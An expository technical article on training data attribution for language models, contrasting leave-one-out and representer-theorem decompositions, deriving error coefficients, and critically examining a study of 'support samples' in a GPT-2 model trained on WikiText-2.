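# Scoring Training Examples by Their Contribution to a Language Model's Predictions

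## Next-token prediction and what it means to score a training example

Training data attribution is the study of how pieces of training data shape what a machine-learning model does. For a language model, an attribution method takes one prediction, called the query, and scores each training example by how much it supports or opposes that prediction. For example, the query might be the word "Warsaw" after "Marie Curie was born in". A training example is the unit the method scores, which may be a document, a sentence or something smaller.

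The idea of scoring training examples is older than language models. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces it to statisticians who deleted single data points from a linear regression and looked at how much the fit changed. Retraining a large language model takes far longer than refitting a regression, so much of the field consists of ways to avoid retraining. A less obvious problem is that "this example mattered" has at least two reasonable meanings, which can give opposite answers about the same document.

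### From a document to a loss

A language model takes a stretch of text, the prefix, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the phrase "So long and thanks for all" as its running example. If each word is one token, this text yields five predictions to learn from: "long" after "So", "and" after "So long", and so on up to "all" after "So long and thanks for". A sample is one prefix together with the token that follows it in the training data. Nobody has to label the samples, because the correct next token is already in the text.

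A document therefore contains about as many samples as tokens. *On Support Samples of Next Word Prediction* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) counts 2.37 million samples in WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, and scores each one separately. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores whole documents instead, defining a document's loss as the average over its tokens. Some papers also call a whole passage a "sample", so it helps to check which unit a number refers to. During training, developers pack several short documents into one context window, with an end-of-text token between them (see the *Transformers* chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook). Unless the software blocks it, a sample's prefix can start in a document unrelated to its next token.

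To predict the next token, the model first computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the prefix. In a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, each layer adds an update to a running vector. According to *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the model then rescales the last layer's vector, multiplies it by an output matrix and applies the softmax function. Most scores use this last vector, just before the output matrix, as the hidden state.

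In the GPT-2 model that Li and colleagues trained, the hidden state has 768 entries. The model also stores a vector of the same length for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. These vectors are the output weights. They come to about 38.6 million numbers, in a model with 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Multiplying a token's output weights with the hidden state, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives that token's logit, its raw score. With θ_v for the output weights of token v and h for the hidden state:

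logit(v) = θ_v · h

Logits can be any size and can be negative. The softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total over all tokens w in the vocabulary:

p(v) = exp(logit(v)) / Σ_w exp(logit(w))

Jurafsky and Martin work through an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

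The loss on a sample is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that token is "all", the loss is −log 0.44, or about 0.82. If it were "that", the loss would be about 2.5. A model that put all its probability on the right token would have a loss of zero.

### The gradient

Training lowers the average loss by making small adjustments to the parameters, and the gradient determines the direction of each adjustment. If one parameter changes by a tiny amount while the others stay fixed, the loss on a sample changes slightly, and the ratio of the change in loss to the change in the parameter is the slope for that parameter. The gradient is the list of all these slopes, so for the GPT-2 model above it has 117 million entries. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The *Logistic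 Regression* chapter of the same textbook compares this to hiking in a canyon by finding the steepest way down to the river and walking in that direction.

The chapter also works through one step by hand for a tiny classifier of film reviews, using a positive review that contains three positive words and two negative ones. All the parameters start at zero, so the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.5 when the right answer is 1, an error of −0.5. Each slope is the error times the input, which gives −0.5 × 3 = −1.5 for the positive-word weight, −0.5 × 2 = −1.0 for the negative-word weight, and −0.5 for a constant term. With a step size of 0.1, the parameters move from zero to 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. The gradient for a language model's output weights has the same form, with the hidden state as the input and the error coefficient as the error.

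Each training example has its own gradient. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that an example can affect a model trained by gradient descent only through the example's gradients, which is why so many attribution scores start from them.

### Two meanings of "this example matters"

Li and colleagues distinguish two grounds for calling a sample important to a model's choice of token. One is counterfactual. Take the example out of the training data, train again, and see what changes. For a single example, the usual measure is the leave-one-out effect:

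effect = (query loss after training without the example) − (query loss after training with it)

Many researchers treat this kind of measurement as the standard for scores that take less compute. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes retraining without the examples as the ground-truth definition of influence, and *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) calls the counterfactual change in test loss a natural ground truth.

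The other basis for a score is a decomposition, which needs no second model. It divides the finished parameters, or one particular logit, into shares that come from each training example. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proved that, under certain conditions on the training objective and on where training stops, a network's output just before the softmax is exactly a sum with one term per training example. Li and colleagues apply the same result to next-token prediction. Under this definition, an example matters if its term is large.

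The two readings come apart as soon as the training data repeats itself. Suppose that two identical documents state that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, and that nothing else in the training data does. Now shrink the model until the arithmetic is easy. There are two possible next tokens, "Warsaw" and "Paris". The logit of "Paris" is fixed at zero, and the logit of "Warsaw" is a single trainable weight θ. Training minimises the loss summed over the documents, plus a small penalty of θ²/200 that stops the weight from growing forever. Solving for the minimum gives:

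| Documents in the training data | Logit of "Warsaw" | Probability of "Warsaw" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3.91 | 0.980 | 0.020 |
| Only one | 3.36 | 0.966 | 0.034 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |

Removing either document lowers the probability only from 0.980 to 0.966, so by the counterfactual standard neither document matters much. But the weight at the minimum is the sum of two equal terms, 1.96 from each document, so each document accounts for half of the logit.

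Both answers are correct, because retraining changes the contribution of the document that stays. When its duplicate is removed, the model's remaining error on that document rises from 0.020 to 0.034, and the document's term grows from 1.96 to 3.36. This increase makes up for most of the contribution lost with the duplicate. The probability falls to 0.5 only when both documents are removed.

In *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, Bai and Zhi (2026) prove that every training point with at least one duplicate has a leave-one-out effect of exactly zero in an idealised model. The model assumes that training points form groups of interchangeable members, and that one member is enough to learn everything the group can contribute. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) reports the same pattern in a toy dataset of clustered points, where the only point with a non-zero effect is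 the one alone in its cluster.

Real training data is full of such repetition. Yu and colleagues note that dozens of differently worded articles may state where Curie was born. So a leave-one-out effect near zero is poor evidence that a document contributed nothing to what the model learned. The model could well retain the fact after a document is deleted, even one that accounts for a large share of the logit.

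One response is to keep using counterfactuals but vary the rest of the training data. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) does this with the Data Shapley value, adapted from game theory. It averages the effect of adding an example over training sets of every size, including small ones that lack its duplicates. In the Warsaw case, each document scores 0.34, half of the 0.67 by which the two together lower the loss. Bai and Zhi get the same even split for any number of duplicates. So part of the disagreement is about what else is in the training data when the example is removed.

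Decomposing the output weights also differs from retraining in which parts of the model can change. The decomposition takes the hidden states as fixed, while retraining can change them too. An example with a tiny term in the output weights could still have strongly shaped the layers below, and the decomposition would miss that effect. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) raises this limitation about its own scores, which address a fixed model, but holds that retraining is not the only ground truth for explaining a particular trained model. That seems right if the question is what a given model contains, but a document's share in the existing weights is not enough to determine what deleting it would do.

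### Global scores, per-query scores and signs

Some scores depend only on the training example, while others measure its effect on a particular query. *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2023) combines a global importance, which is the same for every test case, with a local importance, which measures how similar the training example is to the test case. For example, a passage of garbled text may have a large global importance because the model never learned to predict it, yet have almost no relevance to a query about Marie Curie.

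Adding up an example's per-query scores over a whole test set gives one number for that example. Ghorbani and Zou make this additivity one of their conditions for a fair valuation. They also warn that the result is not a universal value of the data, since it depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training data.

Scores also have signs. Hammoudeh and Lowd call examples that improve a prediction proponents, or excitatory examples, and those that make it worse opponents, or inhibitory examples. Negative scores can be more informative than positive ones. Yeh and colleagues looked at an image classifier that had labelled an antelope as a deer. The training images with the most negative scores for "antelope" showed antelopes together with other animals, but were labelled as the other animal. These images explain fairly specifically why the classifier did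 not predict "antelope", which a list of similar-looking deer would not have done.

The meaning of a positive score depends on the quantity being measured. A positive leave-one-out effect, as defined above, means that the example lowers the loss on the query. A positive share of a logit means only that the example raises that logit, and the token's probability can still fall if another token's logit rises more. In the four-word vocabulary above, an example that adds 0.3 to the logit of "all" and 0.9 to the logit of "the" lowers the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.37.

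### What exact measurement costs

Measuring the leave-one-out effect of each of N examples takes N + 1 training runs: one on the full data and one with each example removed. For the samples in WikiText-2, that is about 2.37 million runs. After that, scoring another query takes little compute by comparison, because it only requires running the stored models on the new prompt.

One run per example is usually not enough. The starting parameters and the order of the data are random, so two runs on identical data can give predictions for a query that differ by more than the effect of a single example. Averaging over more runs reduces this error slowly. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes about four times as many runs.

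*LoRIF* (2026) shows how many training runs it can take to measure the effect of removing a single passage from the training set. The experiment used GPT2-small and 1,024 passages of Wikipedia text, and tested 50 of the passages. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the passages and 50 models with one passage missing, which makes 2,550 runs. All the runs for a given seed used the same starting parameters and data order, to reduce noise. Testing all 1,024 passages in the same way would have taken 51,250 runs, for a training set that is tiny by the standards of language models.

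Removing one example at a time still misses the combined effect of the two Warsaw documents. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the effect of a group of related examples is often much larger than the sum of its members' individual effects. Capturing every such interaction would require a model for every possible subset of the training data. Each example is either in or out, so N examples have 2^N subsets, which is 256 for eight examples and about 1.1 quadrillion for fifty. The exact Shapley value requires results from every subset, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate it from random orderings of the data. Influence functions avoid retraining by estimating the leave-one-out effect from gradients and curvature, and a decomposition needs only the model already trained.

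## The error coefficient: what one sample adds to a token's output weights

Yeh and colleagues split a network's output into one term per training example using a representer theorem, which expresses a trained model as a weighted sum over its training data. Their theorem concerns only the last layer, so the layers below can have any design. The proof sets the derivative of the training loss to zero and rearranges the resulting equation. The formula holds exactly only under conditions that ordinary language-model training rarely meets.

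### From the loss to the formula

Number the samples in the training data from 1 to N. Sample i consists of a prefix x_i and its next token y_i, and φ(x_i) is the hidden state that the model computes from the prefix. For next-token prediction, Li and colleagues assume that training minimises

L = −(1/N) Σ_i log p(y_i|x_i) + λ‖θ‖²

The first part is the average loss over the samples. The second is L2 regularisation, a penalty like the one in the Warsaw example. It is a small positive number λ times the sum of the squared parameters. Here θ stands for all the parameters and θ_v for the output weights of one token v.

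The softmax splits the logarithm of a probability into two terms:

log p(y|x) = θ_y · φ(x) − log Z, where Z = Σ_w exp(θ_w · φ(x))

The first term contains θ_v only if the sample's next token is v, and its derivative is then φ(x). Write 1[y = v] for a number that is 1 if the next token is v and 0 if it is not, and the derivative is 1[y = v] φ(x) in every case. The second term always contains θ_v, because Z adds up all the tokens in the vocabulary. The derivative of log Z is exp(θ_v · φ(x)) / Z times φ(x), and that fraction is the probability p(v|x). Subtracting gives

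derivative of log p(y|x) with respect to θ_v = (1[y = v] − p(v|x)) φ(x)

The penalty contributes 2λθ_v. At a stationary point, where the derivative of L is zero, the two parts cancel:

−(1/N) Σ_i (1[y_i = v] − p(v|x_i)) φ(x_i) + 2λθ_v = 0

and therefore

θ_v = (1/2Nλ) Σ_i (1[y_i = v] − p(v|x_i)) φ(x_i)

So the output weights of a token are a sum of hidden states, one from each sample, and each hidden state comes with a multiplier between −1 and 1. This multiplier is the error coefficient, α:

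α = 1[y_i = v] − p(v|x_i)

The factor 1/(2Nλ) is the same for every sample, so it affects the size of the weights but not how the samples compare. In the smallest case, the two Warsaw documents, the hidden state is always 1 and the factor is 100. After training on both documents, the model still has an error of 0.0196 on each, so each contributes 1.96 to the weight.

Every sample has a coefficient for every token in the vocabulary, so GPT-2 has 50,257 coefficients per sample. A sample's coefficients add up to zero because the probabilities add up to one. The sample therefore takes away as much from the other tokens in total as it adds for its actual next token.

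### Samples that pull towards a token and samples that push away

Take v = "Paris", and suppose that a finished model gives these probabilities on three samples from its training data:

| Sample | Prefix | Next token | p(Paris) | α for "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "The two sides signed the treaty in" | Paris | 0.05 | +0.95 |
| B | "After moving to France, she settled in" | Lyon | 0.92 | −0.92 |
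| C | "The capital of France is" | Paris | 0.98 | +0.02 |

Sample A adds 0.95 times its hidden state to the output weights of "Paris" (before multiplying by the common factor). This raises the logit of "Paris" after A's prefix and other prefixes with similar hidden states. Sample B subtracts 0.92 times its hidden state, which lowers the logit of "Paris" after prefixes with hidden states similar to B's.

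Li and colleagues call a sample a support sample of v if its coefficient for v has an absolute value of at least 0.9. A Type-1 support sample, such as A, has v as its next token, but the model gives v a low probability. Training on it makes the model more likely to predict v. A Type-2 support sample, such as B, has a different next token, but the model gives v a high probability. Training on it makes the model less likely to predict v. B is not a faulty piece of text, and without samples like it, the model would be even more likely to write "Paris" after any mention of settling in France.

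B also has a coefficient for "Lyon", which is at least +0.92 because the model gave "Paris" 0.92 and "Lyon" at most 0.08. So B is Type-2 for "Paris" and Type-1 for "Lyon". Every Type-2 support sample is likewise Type-1 for its actual next token, since a wrong token with a probability of at least 0.9 leaves at most 0.1 for the right one. The support samples of all tokens together are therefore exactly the samples whose actual next token has a probability of 0.1 or less.

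The reverse does not hold. In sample A, the remaining 0.95 probability could be spread over "Geneva", "Vienna", "London" and dozens of other places, none of them near 0.9. A would then be Type-1 for "Paris" but not Type-2 for any token. The Type-2 label adds no samples to the overall set, but it identifies the token that the model wrongly expected.

### Why a well-learned sample scores near zero

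Sample C states most plainly that Paris is the capital of France, yet its coefficient is about one forty-eighth of A's. This follows from the penalty, which constantly shrinks the output weights towards zero. At a stationary point, the samples' gradients exactly offset this shrinkage. A sample that the model predicts almost perfectly has almost no gradient, so it offsets almost none of the shrinkage. Yeh and colleagues describe α as an example's "resistance" to making the weights smaller.

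The coefficient thus measures the error that remains at the end of training. It is a poor guide to how much the model learned from a sample during training, since a sample the model had learned completely would have a coefficient of zero.

A large error can mean that the text is unusual, difficult or wrong. Yeh and colleagues used α to find wrong labels in the training data of a simple classifier of automobiles and horses. They flipped 40 percent of the labels, then simulated a person who inspects the examples in order of the size of α and corrects any wrong label. Checking in this order found as many wrong labels as checking in an order based on influence functions, and the corrected data gave higher test accuracy. The sensitivity to large errors is a weakness when the scores are used to explain individual predictions. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that such scores tend to favour the training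 examples with the largest losses, so nearly the same examples rank highest for every test case of a given class.

Small coefficients can also add up. Forty-eight samples like C, with the same hidden state, contribute slightly more than one sample like A. In the Warsaw example, both documents are far below the 0.9 threshold, so neither is a support sample, although together they account for the entire weight. The threshold selects samples with large individual terms, which may not make up most of the sum.

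### Reaching a stationary point

The formula requires only the derivative with respect to the output weights to be zero, not the whole network to be at a stationary point. The full network may not have one. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) shows how weight decay, which shrinks parameters as an L2 penalty does, can rule one out. If part of a network can shrink without changing the output, as normalisation layers sometimes allow, then shrinking it further always lowers the penalty. But with the hidden states held fixed, the loss is a convex function of the output weights, and the L2 penalty gives it exactly one minimum.

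Yeh and colleagues therefore fine-tune the last layer after ordinary training, using a more precise optimisation method, until its gradient is close to zero. They apply the L2 penalty to this layer only. They tested the method on VGG-16, an image classifier, with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. With λ = 0.001, the outputs they rebuilt from the sum over training images had a correlation of almost 1 with the classifier's actual outputs, on both training and test images. The whole procedure took less than a minute.

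This is good evidence that the fine-tuning works, but it does not apply directly to the coefficients in the Paris table. Yeh and colleagues wanted to explain the already trained VGG-16, so they fitted the last layer to the original model's own output probabilities instead of the true labels. The coefficient then becomes the original model's probability minus the refitted model's probability. Suppose the refitted model in the Paris example gives "Paris" a probability of 0.06 on sample A, where the original gave 0.05. A's coefficient would be −0.01 instead of +0.95. The outputs would still match, but the list of important samples would be very different.

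Fitting to the true labels keeps α a prediction error, but it can change the model. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) points out that tuning the last layer to convergence produces new parameters, and so a new model. Hammoudeh and Lowd add that this makes comparisons with other attribution methods harder, since the methods may explain different parameters. They also think a last layer is rarely at a stationary point when training ends, and expect poor estimates without fine-tuning. They describe an alternative by Sui and colleagues that skips fine-tuning. It estimates how far the final parameters are from a stationary point and changes the definition of α accordingly, which also makes the scores depend less on an example's loss.

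### Stopping early

Li and colleagues trained their GPT-2 model until the loss converged and chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text. They don't report fine-tuning the output weights to a stationary point or checking that the sum over samples reproduces those weights.

The size of the resulting error follows from the derivation. If g is the gradient of the regularised loss with respect to θ_v at the chosen checkpoint, the equation becomes

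θ_v = (1/2Nλ) Σ_i α_i φ(x_i) + g/(2λ)

Dividing by 2λ magnifies the leftover gradient. With λ = 0.001, for example, the gradient is multiplied by 500, so one that looks negligible on a training chart can outweigh everything else in the equation.

In the Warsaw example, suppose the weight starts at zero and training on both documents stops when the probability of "Warsaw" reaches 0.9. The weight is then 2.2. Each document still has an error of 0.1, so the formula gives 100 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 20, about nine times the true value. The documents still get equal shares, so their ranking is unaffected, but the shares no longer add up to the weight.

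Away from a stationary point, α times the hidden state is still exactly the direction in which the sample would move the output weights at the next training step. That change can differ a lot from what the sample has already contributed to the model.

Choosing a checkpoint by validation loss makes a large leftover gradient more likely, because the validation loss often starts to rise while the training loss is still falling. Li and colleagues' model had an average loss of 3.28 on its training samples and 5.08 on the test set. Given this gap, more training would probably have lowered the training loss further. Training the whole network to its minimum may not be feasible. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) trained a transformer on the same WikiText-2 text with plain gradient descent for 15,000 steps, and calls training it to completion computationally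 impractical.

Refitting only the output weights would be much easier. The hidden states of 2.37 million samples, with 768 entries each, come to about 1.8 billion numbers, or roughly 7 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Comparing the formula with the existing weights takes even less work, since it needs only one pass over the training data. A partial test needs no data at all. Each sample's coefficients add up to zero over the vocabulary, so the output weights of all tokens must add up to the zero vector at a stationary point. Passing this test is necessary for a model to satisfy the formula, but not sufficient.

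Larger training runs do not seem to settle at stationary points either. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) finds that gradients tend to grow during training with two common learning-rate schedules. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) shows a model with 120 million parameters whose gradient more than doubled in size towards the end.

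These measurements are only indirect evidence about the formula. They cover the whole network, and Defazio's explanation concerns weights affected by normalisation layers, whereas the output weights feed directly into the softmax. Small-batch gradients are also noisy, and the noise would remain even if the gradient over all the data were zero. Still, a flat loss curve is not enough to show that the output weights have reached a stationary point.

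### Decoupled weight decay

Developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimiser (a rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) that has no L2 penalty in its loss. It shrinks the parameters in a separate operation, called decoupled weight decay. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, write the update of a single parameter w as

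new w = (1 − ηλ) × old w − η × m / (√s + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the parameter's recent gradients, s is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Here λ is the strength of the weight decay, which *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives as typically 0.1 for language models.

Suppose that training does settle, so that w stops changing. The shrinkage then balances the gradient step, and w = −m / (λ√s), leaving out ε. For entry j of the output weights of v, this means

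θ_v,j = (1 / (λ√s_j)) × (1/N) Σ_i α_i φ_j(x_i)

The error coefficients and hidden states are the same as before, but each entry of the vector now has its own factor, 1/√s_j, so entries whose gradients are usually small count for more. This does not affect a ranking by α alone, but it can change the share of a logit that each sample accounts for. If the L2 penalty were part of the loss instead, its gradient would also be divided by √s, the factor would cancel out, and the original formula would still hold. So a paper that reports "weight decay" does not necessarily meet the theorem's second condition. Li and colleagues adjusted their L2 regularisation through a weight-decay setting, whose effect depends on the optimiser.

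Without a penalty, λ is zero and the formula would divide by zero. Li and colleagues note that a model trained on something other than the usual next-token loss could have different coefficients, because the coefficients come from the derivative of the training loss.

### One pass through the data

When a model sees each sample only once, its final weights depend on the errors it made at the time. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, give an exact formula for this. For any linear layer trained by plain gradient descent, the final weights equal the starting weights plus a sum over every training step. Applied to output weights, with one sample per step, it reads

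θ_v = starting θ_v + Σ_t η_t α_t φ_t(x_t)

Here α_t and φ_t are the error coefficient and hidden state at step t, computed with the model's parameters at that step. The formula does not require a stationary point or a penalty.

This can change the comparison between samples A and C. Suppose the model trains on both samples three times. On C, the probability of "Paris" before each update is 0.01, 0.60 and 0.95, so the coefficients are 0.99, 0.40 and 0.05, which add up to 1.44. On A, the probabilities are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, so the coefficients add up to 2.92. If the learning rate is constant and the hidden states barely change, A contributes about twice as much as C, instead of the 48 times as much calculated from the final errors.

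The drawback is that storing the hidden state and a coefficient for every vocabulary token in GPT-2 would take 51,025 numbers for each visit to a sample, or about 480 gigabytes for one pass over WikiText-2. Irie and colleagues ran their analysis on small image classifiers and small language models, including one trained on WikiText-2.

Weight decay makes older updates count less in this sum. Wang and Aitchison show that weights trained with AdamW are a moving average of past updates, with a timescale of 1/(ηλ) steps. With a constant learning rate η of 0.0006 and a weight decay λ of 0.1, that is about 16,700 steps. An update from 16,700 steps ago counts 37 percent as much as the latest one, and an update from 50,000 steps ago counts 5 percent as much.

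The two formulas agree in one case, when training with an L2 penalty reaches a stationary point and then continues for many timescales. The old errors fade out and only the final errors remain in the sum, which becomes the representer theorem's formula, with the same factor for every sample. A model trained in a single pass never reaches this case because it does not return to its early samples.

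Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured what single-pass training does to the remaining errors. They took finished models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters and computed the loss on the training batches again, in the order in which the models had seen them. On early batches, the models did about as well as on text they had never seen. The loss was lowest on batches from a particular stretch later in training, whose position depended mainly on the learning-rate schedule and the AdamW timescale. To predict where it falls, the researchers start from the weight that the update at step i has in the final parameters after T steps:

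c_i = η_i λ × (1 − η_{i+1} λ) × … × (1 − η_T λ)

Each update is scaled by the learning rate at its step, and every later step shrinks it slightly. The resulting weight is combined with a correction for early updates, which also lose their effect because the rest of the model changes after them.

Bergsma and colleagues suggest that a low loss on a batch may mean that the batch contributed more to the final model. But a low loss also means small error coefficients. Of two equally difficult samples, the one that changed the weights more could therefore get the lower score because of when the model saw it during training. The effect is an average over many batches and shrinks as models train on more data per parameter, so it may matter less for heavily trained models.

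### Taking the hidden states as given

The derivation treats φ(x_i) as a constant when it differentiates with respect to θ_v. This is wrong if the output weights also affect the hidden states, as they do in the standard GPT-2 design, because the same vectors serve as output weights and as input vectors for the tokens in a prefix. If Li and colleagues kept this design, the formula would need an extra term, even at an exact stationary point, for the effect of θ_v on every sample that has v in its prefix.

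In a model with separate input and output vectors, the extra term disappears, but the formula still covers only the last layer. Hammoudeh and Lowd found in earlier work that some attacks on training data, in which someone plants harmful examples, are clearly visible in a network's last layer, while others are visible only in its first. Both attacks targeted the same kind of network and the same dataset, so a score based on output weights would have caught only the attack visible in the last layer.

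## Support samples: what the coefficients show in a trained model

Li and colleagues computed the error coefficients of their GPT-2 model for every sample in WikiText-2. They then tried several ways of removing samples with large or small coefficients to find out what each group contributes to the model.

### More than half of the samples pass the threshold

With a threshold of 0.9, 54 percent of the samples (1.29 million of 2.37 million) are support samples. The name is reminiscent of support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose decision boundary depends on a subset, often small, of the training points. Li and colleagues take the large share in GPT-2 to mean that the model found few general patterns and could not rely on a few representative samples.

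The share of support samples follows largely from the model's loss. A sample counts as a support sample if the model gives the actual next token a probability below 0.1, which means a loss above 2.3. The model's average loss is 3.28 on the training samples and 5.08 on the test set, equivalent to geometric mean probabilities of about 0.038 and 0.006. At these losses, most next tokens get a low probability, so support samples are largely the samples that the model still predicts badly.

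The average loss on the support samples alone is 5.30, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.5 percent. The remaining samples therefore have an average loss of about 0.9, and the support samples account for about seven-eighths of the total training loss.

Even a perfect model would give some text a low probability. After "The meeting took place in", for example, dozens of places are plausible, so the model would give most of them less than 10 percent. The support samples therefore include text that nobody could predict, as well as text that a better model would have learned.

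Li and colleagues chose 0.9 because the number of samples jumps there. When each sample is represented by its largest coefficient, 9.27 percent of samples lie between 0.8 and 0.9, and 54.16 percent between 0.9 and 1. Part of this jump comes from the scale, because the top interval covers every next-token probability from 10 percent down to almost zero. A probability of 9 percent is therefore in the same interval as one in a million.

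The paper's other argument for a threshold of 0.9 is that the number of support samples falls sharply between 0.9 and 1. But the softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so no coefficient can reach 1. The number therefore has to fall to zero, and the size of the fall is just the number of samples above 0.9. The method works with any threshold, as the paper points out, but the share of training data classed as support samples depends on the choice. It is 54 percent at 0.9 and would have been 63 percent at 0.8.

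### Which tokens have support samples

Every support sample is Type-1 for its own next token, so the average token has about 26 of them, but the distribution is very uneven. Li and colleagues count 18,657 support samples for "and", 16,690 for "in", 15,309 for "a", 13,339 for "the" and 10,894 for "to", while 58 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary have fewer than ten. They conclude that the model's predictions follow clear patterns for most tokens.

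A simpler explanation is that most tokens are rare. WikiText-2 has only 47 samples per vocabulary token on average, and common words account for many of those. A token that occurs eight times cannot have ten Type-1 support samples, even if the model fails on all eight. The share of a token's occurrences that are support samples would be more informative than the count.

Rarity also explains the paper's example, the token "etts", which ends some proper names. "Burnetts" and "Corbetts" each occur once in the training data, and the samples in which "etts" completes them are support samples. "Plunketts" occurs 68 times, and the model has learned to complete it.

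The share of support samples also varies with the next token's part of speech. It is 86 percent for verbs and 20 percent for punctuation marks. Adverbs, numbers, adjectives and nouns are also above the overall share of 54 percent, while determiners, prepositions and auxiliary verbs are below it. Li and colleagues infer that the output weights hold more information about verbs than about punctuation.

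Token frequency and the few preceding words, rather than grammar, probably explain much of the gap between 86 and 20 percent, and may explain most of it. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five GPT-2-style models with 124 million parameters and measured their loss on a million tokens of unseen text. Token frequency alone explained 27 percent of the variation in loss late in training. Adding each token's probability given the four tokens before it explained another 33 percentage points. Part of speech added only about 1 point, but they entered it last, so any variation it shares with frequency had already been attributed to frequency. After these corrections, verbs still had a higher loss than punctuation marks, so the direction of the difference is real.

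### Subtracting samples from the output weights

To test the two types of support sample, Li and colleagues picked two tokens, "hens" and "ction", each with ten support samples, five of each type. They subtracted the terms of chosen samples from the output weights of all tokens, without retraining. They then measured the loss again, both on the training samples that have the token as their next token and on all training samples.

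| Terms subtracted | Loss on "hens" | Loss on all samples | Loss on "ction" | Loss on all samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 3.28 | 0.56 | 3.28 |
| Five Type-1 samples | 16.73 | 3.35 | 33.09 | 3.28 |
| Five Type-2 samples | 0.00 | 4.75 | 0.00 | 3.90 |
| All ten support samples | 2.37 | 4.45 | 1.50 | 3.52 |
| Ten random samples | 0.27 | 3.75 | 0.51 | 3.80 |

Without the five Type-1 samples, the typical probability of "hens" when it is the correct next token drops from 79 percent to about one in 18 million. The model had predicted most occurrences of "hens" well, so their coefficients were small, but those predictions depended heavily on the terms of these five samples, which it still predicted badly. The loss on all samples barely changes because so few have "hens" as the next token.

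Subtracting the Type-2 samples removes negative terms, which raises the logit of "hens" after most prefixes. The model then predicts "hens" perfectly where "hens" is correct, but also predicts it in many places where it is wrong, and the loss on all samples rises from 3.28 to 4.75. This explanation depends on the hidden states of different prefixes having dot products of zero or more, as the paper states. A negative dot product would reverse the effect on that prefix.

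According to Li and colleagues, methods that select training data by how poorly a model predicts it account only for Type-1 samples and miss the importance of Type-2 samples. In practice, such methods would keep the Type-2 samples too, because each is also a Type-1 sample for its actual next token.

Subtracting ten random samples out of 2.37 million, as shown in the last row, raised the average training loss by 0.47. Deleting 1.08 million random samples and retraining the output weights raised the test loss by only 0.10. Retraining lets the remaining samples make up for the missing ones, as in the Warsaw example, and subtraction does not. The size of the effect also depends on the factor that multiplies each term. The paper omits this factor from its sums for the two types and does not give the value used for the subtraction. The subtraction test is therefore better evidence for the direction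 in which each type pushes the model than for how strongly it does so.

"Hens" and "ction" are also unusual in having any Type-2 support samples, because the model is seldom confident enough in a wrong token to produce one. Li and colleagues drew a network that links the actual next token of each Type-2 sample to the token the model wrongly predicted. It contains 1,690 tokens, about 3 percent of the vocabulary, and 1,993 links. The equals sign has the most incoming links, because the model confidently predicted it in place of 242 different tokens. "Of", "s", the comma and "@" come next.

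WikiText puts section headings between equals signs and writes a hyphen inside a word as "@-@". So two of these five tokens are part of rigid formatting, where a model can become very confident but is occasionally wrong. The Type-2 samples may therefore reflect this pattern more than factual mix-ups like the Paris and Lyon example.

### Retraining without the well-predicted samples

If support samples matter most, a model might do just as well without the other 46 percent of the training data. Li and colleagues tested this with three ways of removing samples. Hard removal keeps only the support samples. Soft removal keeps samples at random, favoring those with larger coefficients, so that some well-predicted samples remain. Random removal drops as many samples as hard removal but ignores the coefficients. The researchers applied each method twice, once retraining only the output weights on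 the original model's hidden states and once training the full model.

| Removal | Test loss, output weights only | Support samples, output weights only | Test loss, full model | Support samples, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.08 | 1.29 million | 5.08 | 1.29 million |
| Hard | 5.64 | 1.90 million | 6.57 | 2.36 million |
| Soft | 5.13 | 1.33 million | 5.69 | 1.76 million |
| Random | 5.18 | 1.38 million | 5.47 | 1.45 million |

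The support samples in this table come from the whole original training set, including the samples that the new model never saw.

When only the output weights change, soft and random removal barely worsen the results. Soft removal is slightly better, which fits the idea that support samples matter most for these weights. But the difference is 0.05, and the paper gives one result per condition, with no spread over repeated runs, although the order of the results is the same in a larger model with 774 million parameters. The hidden states come from a model trained on all the samples, so the removed samples still affect the result through the layers below.

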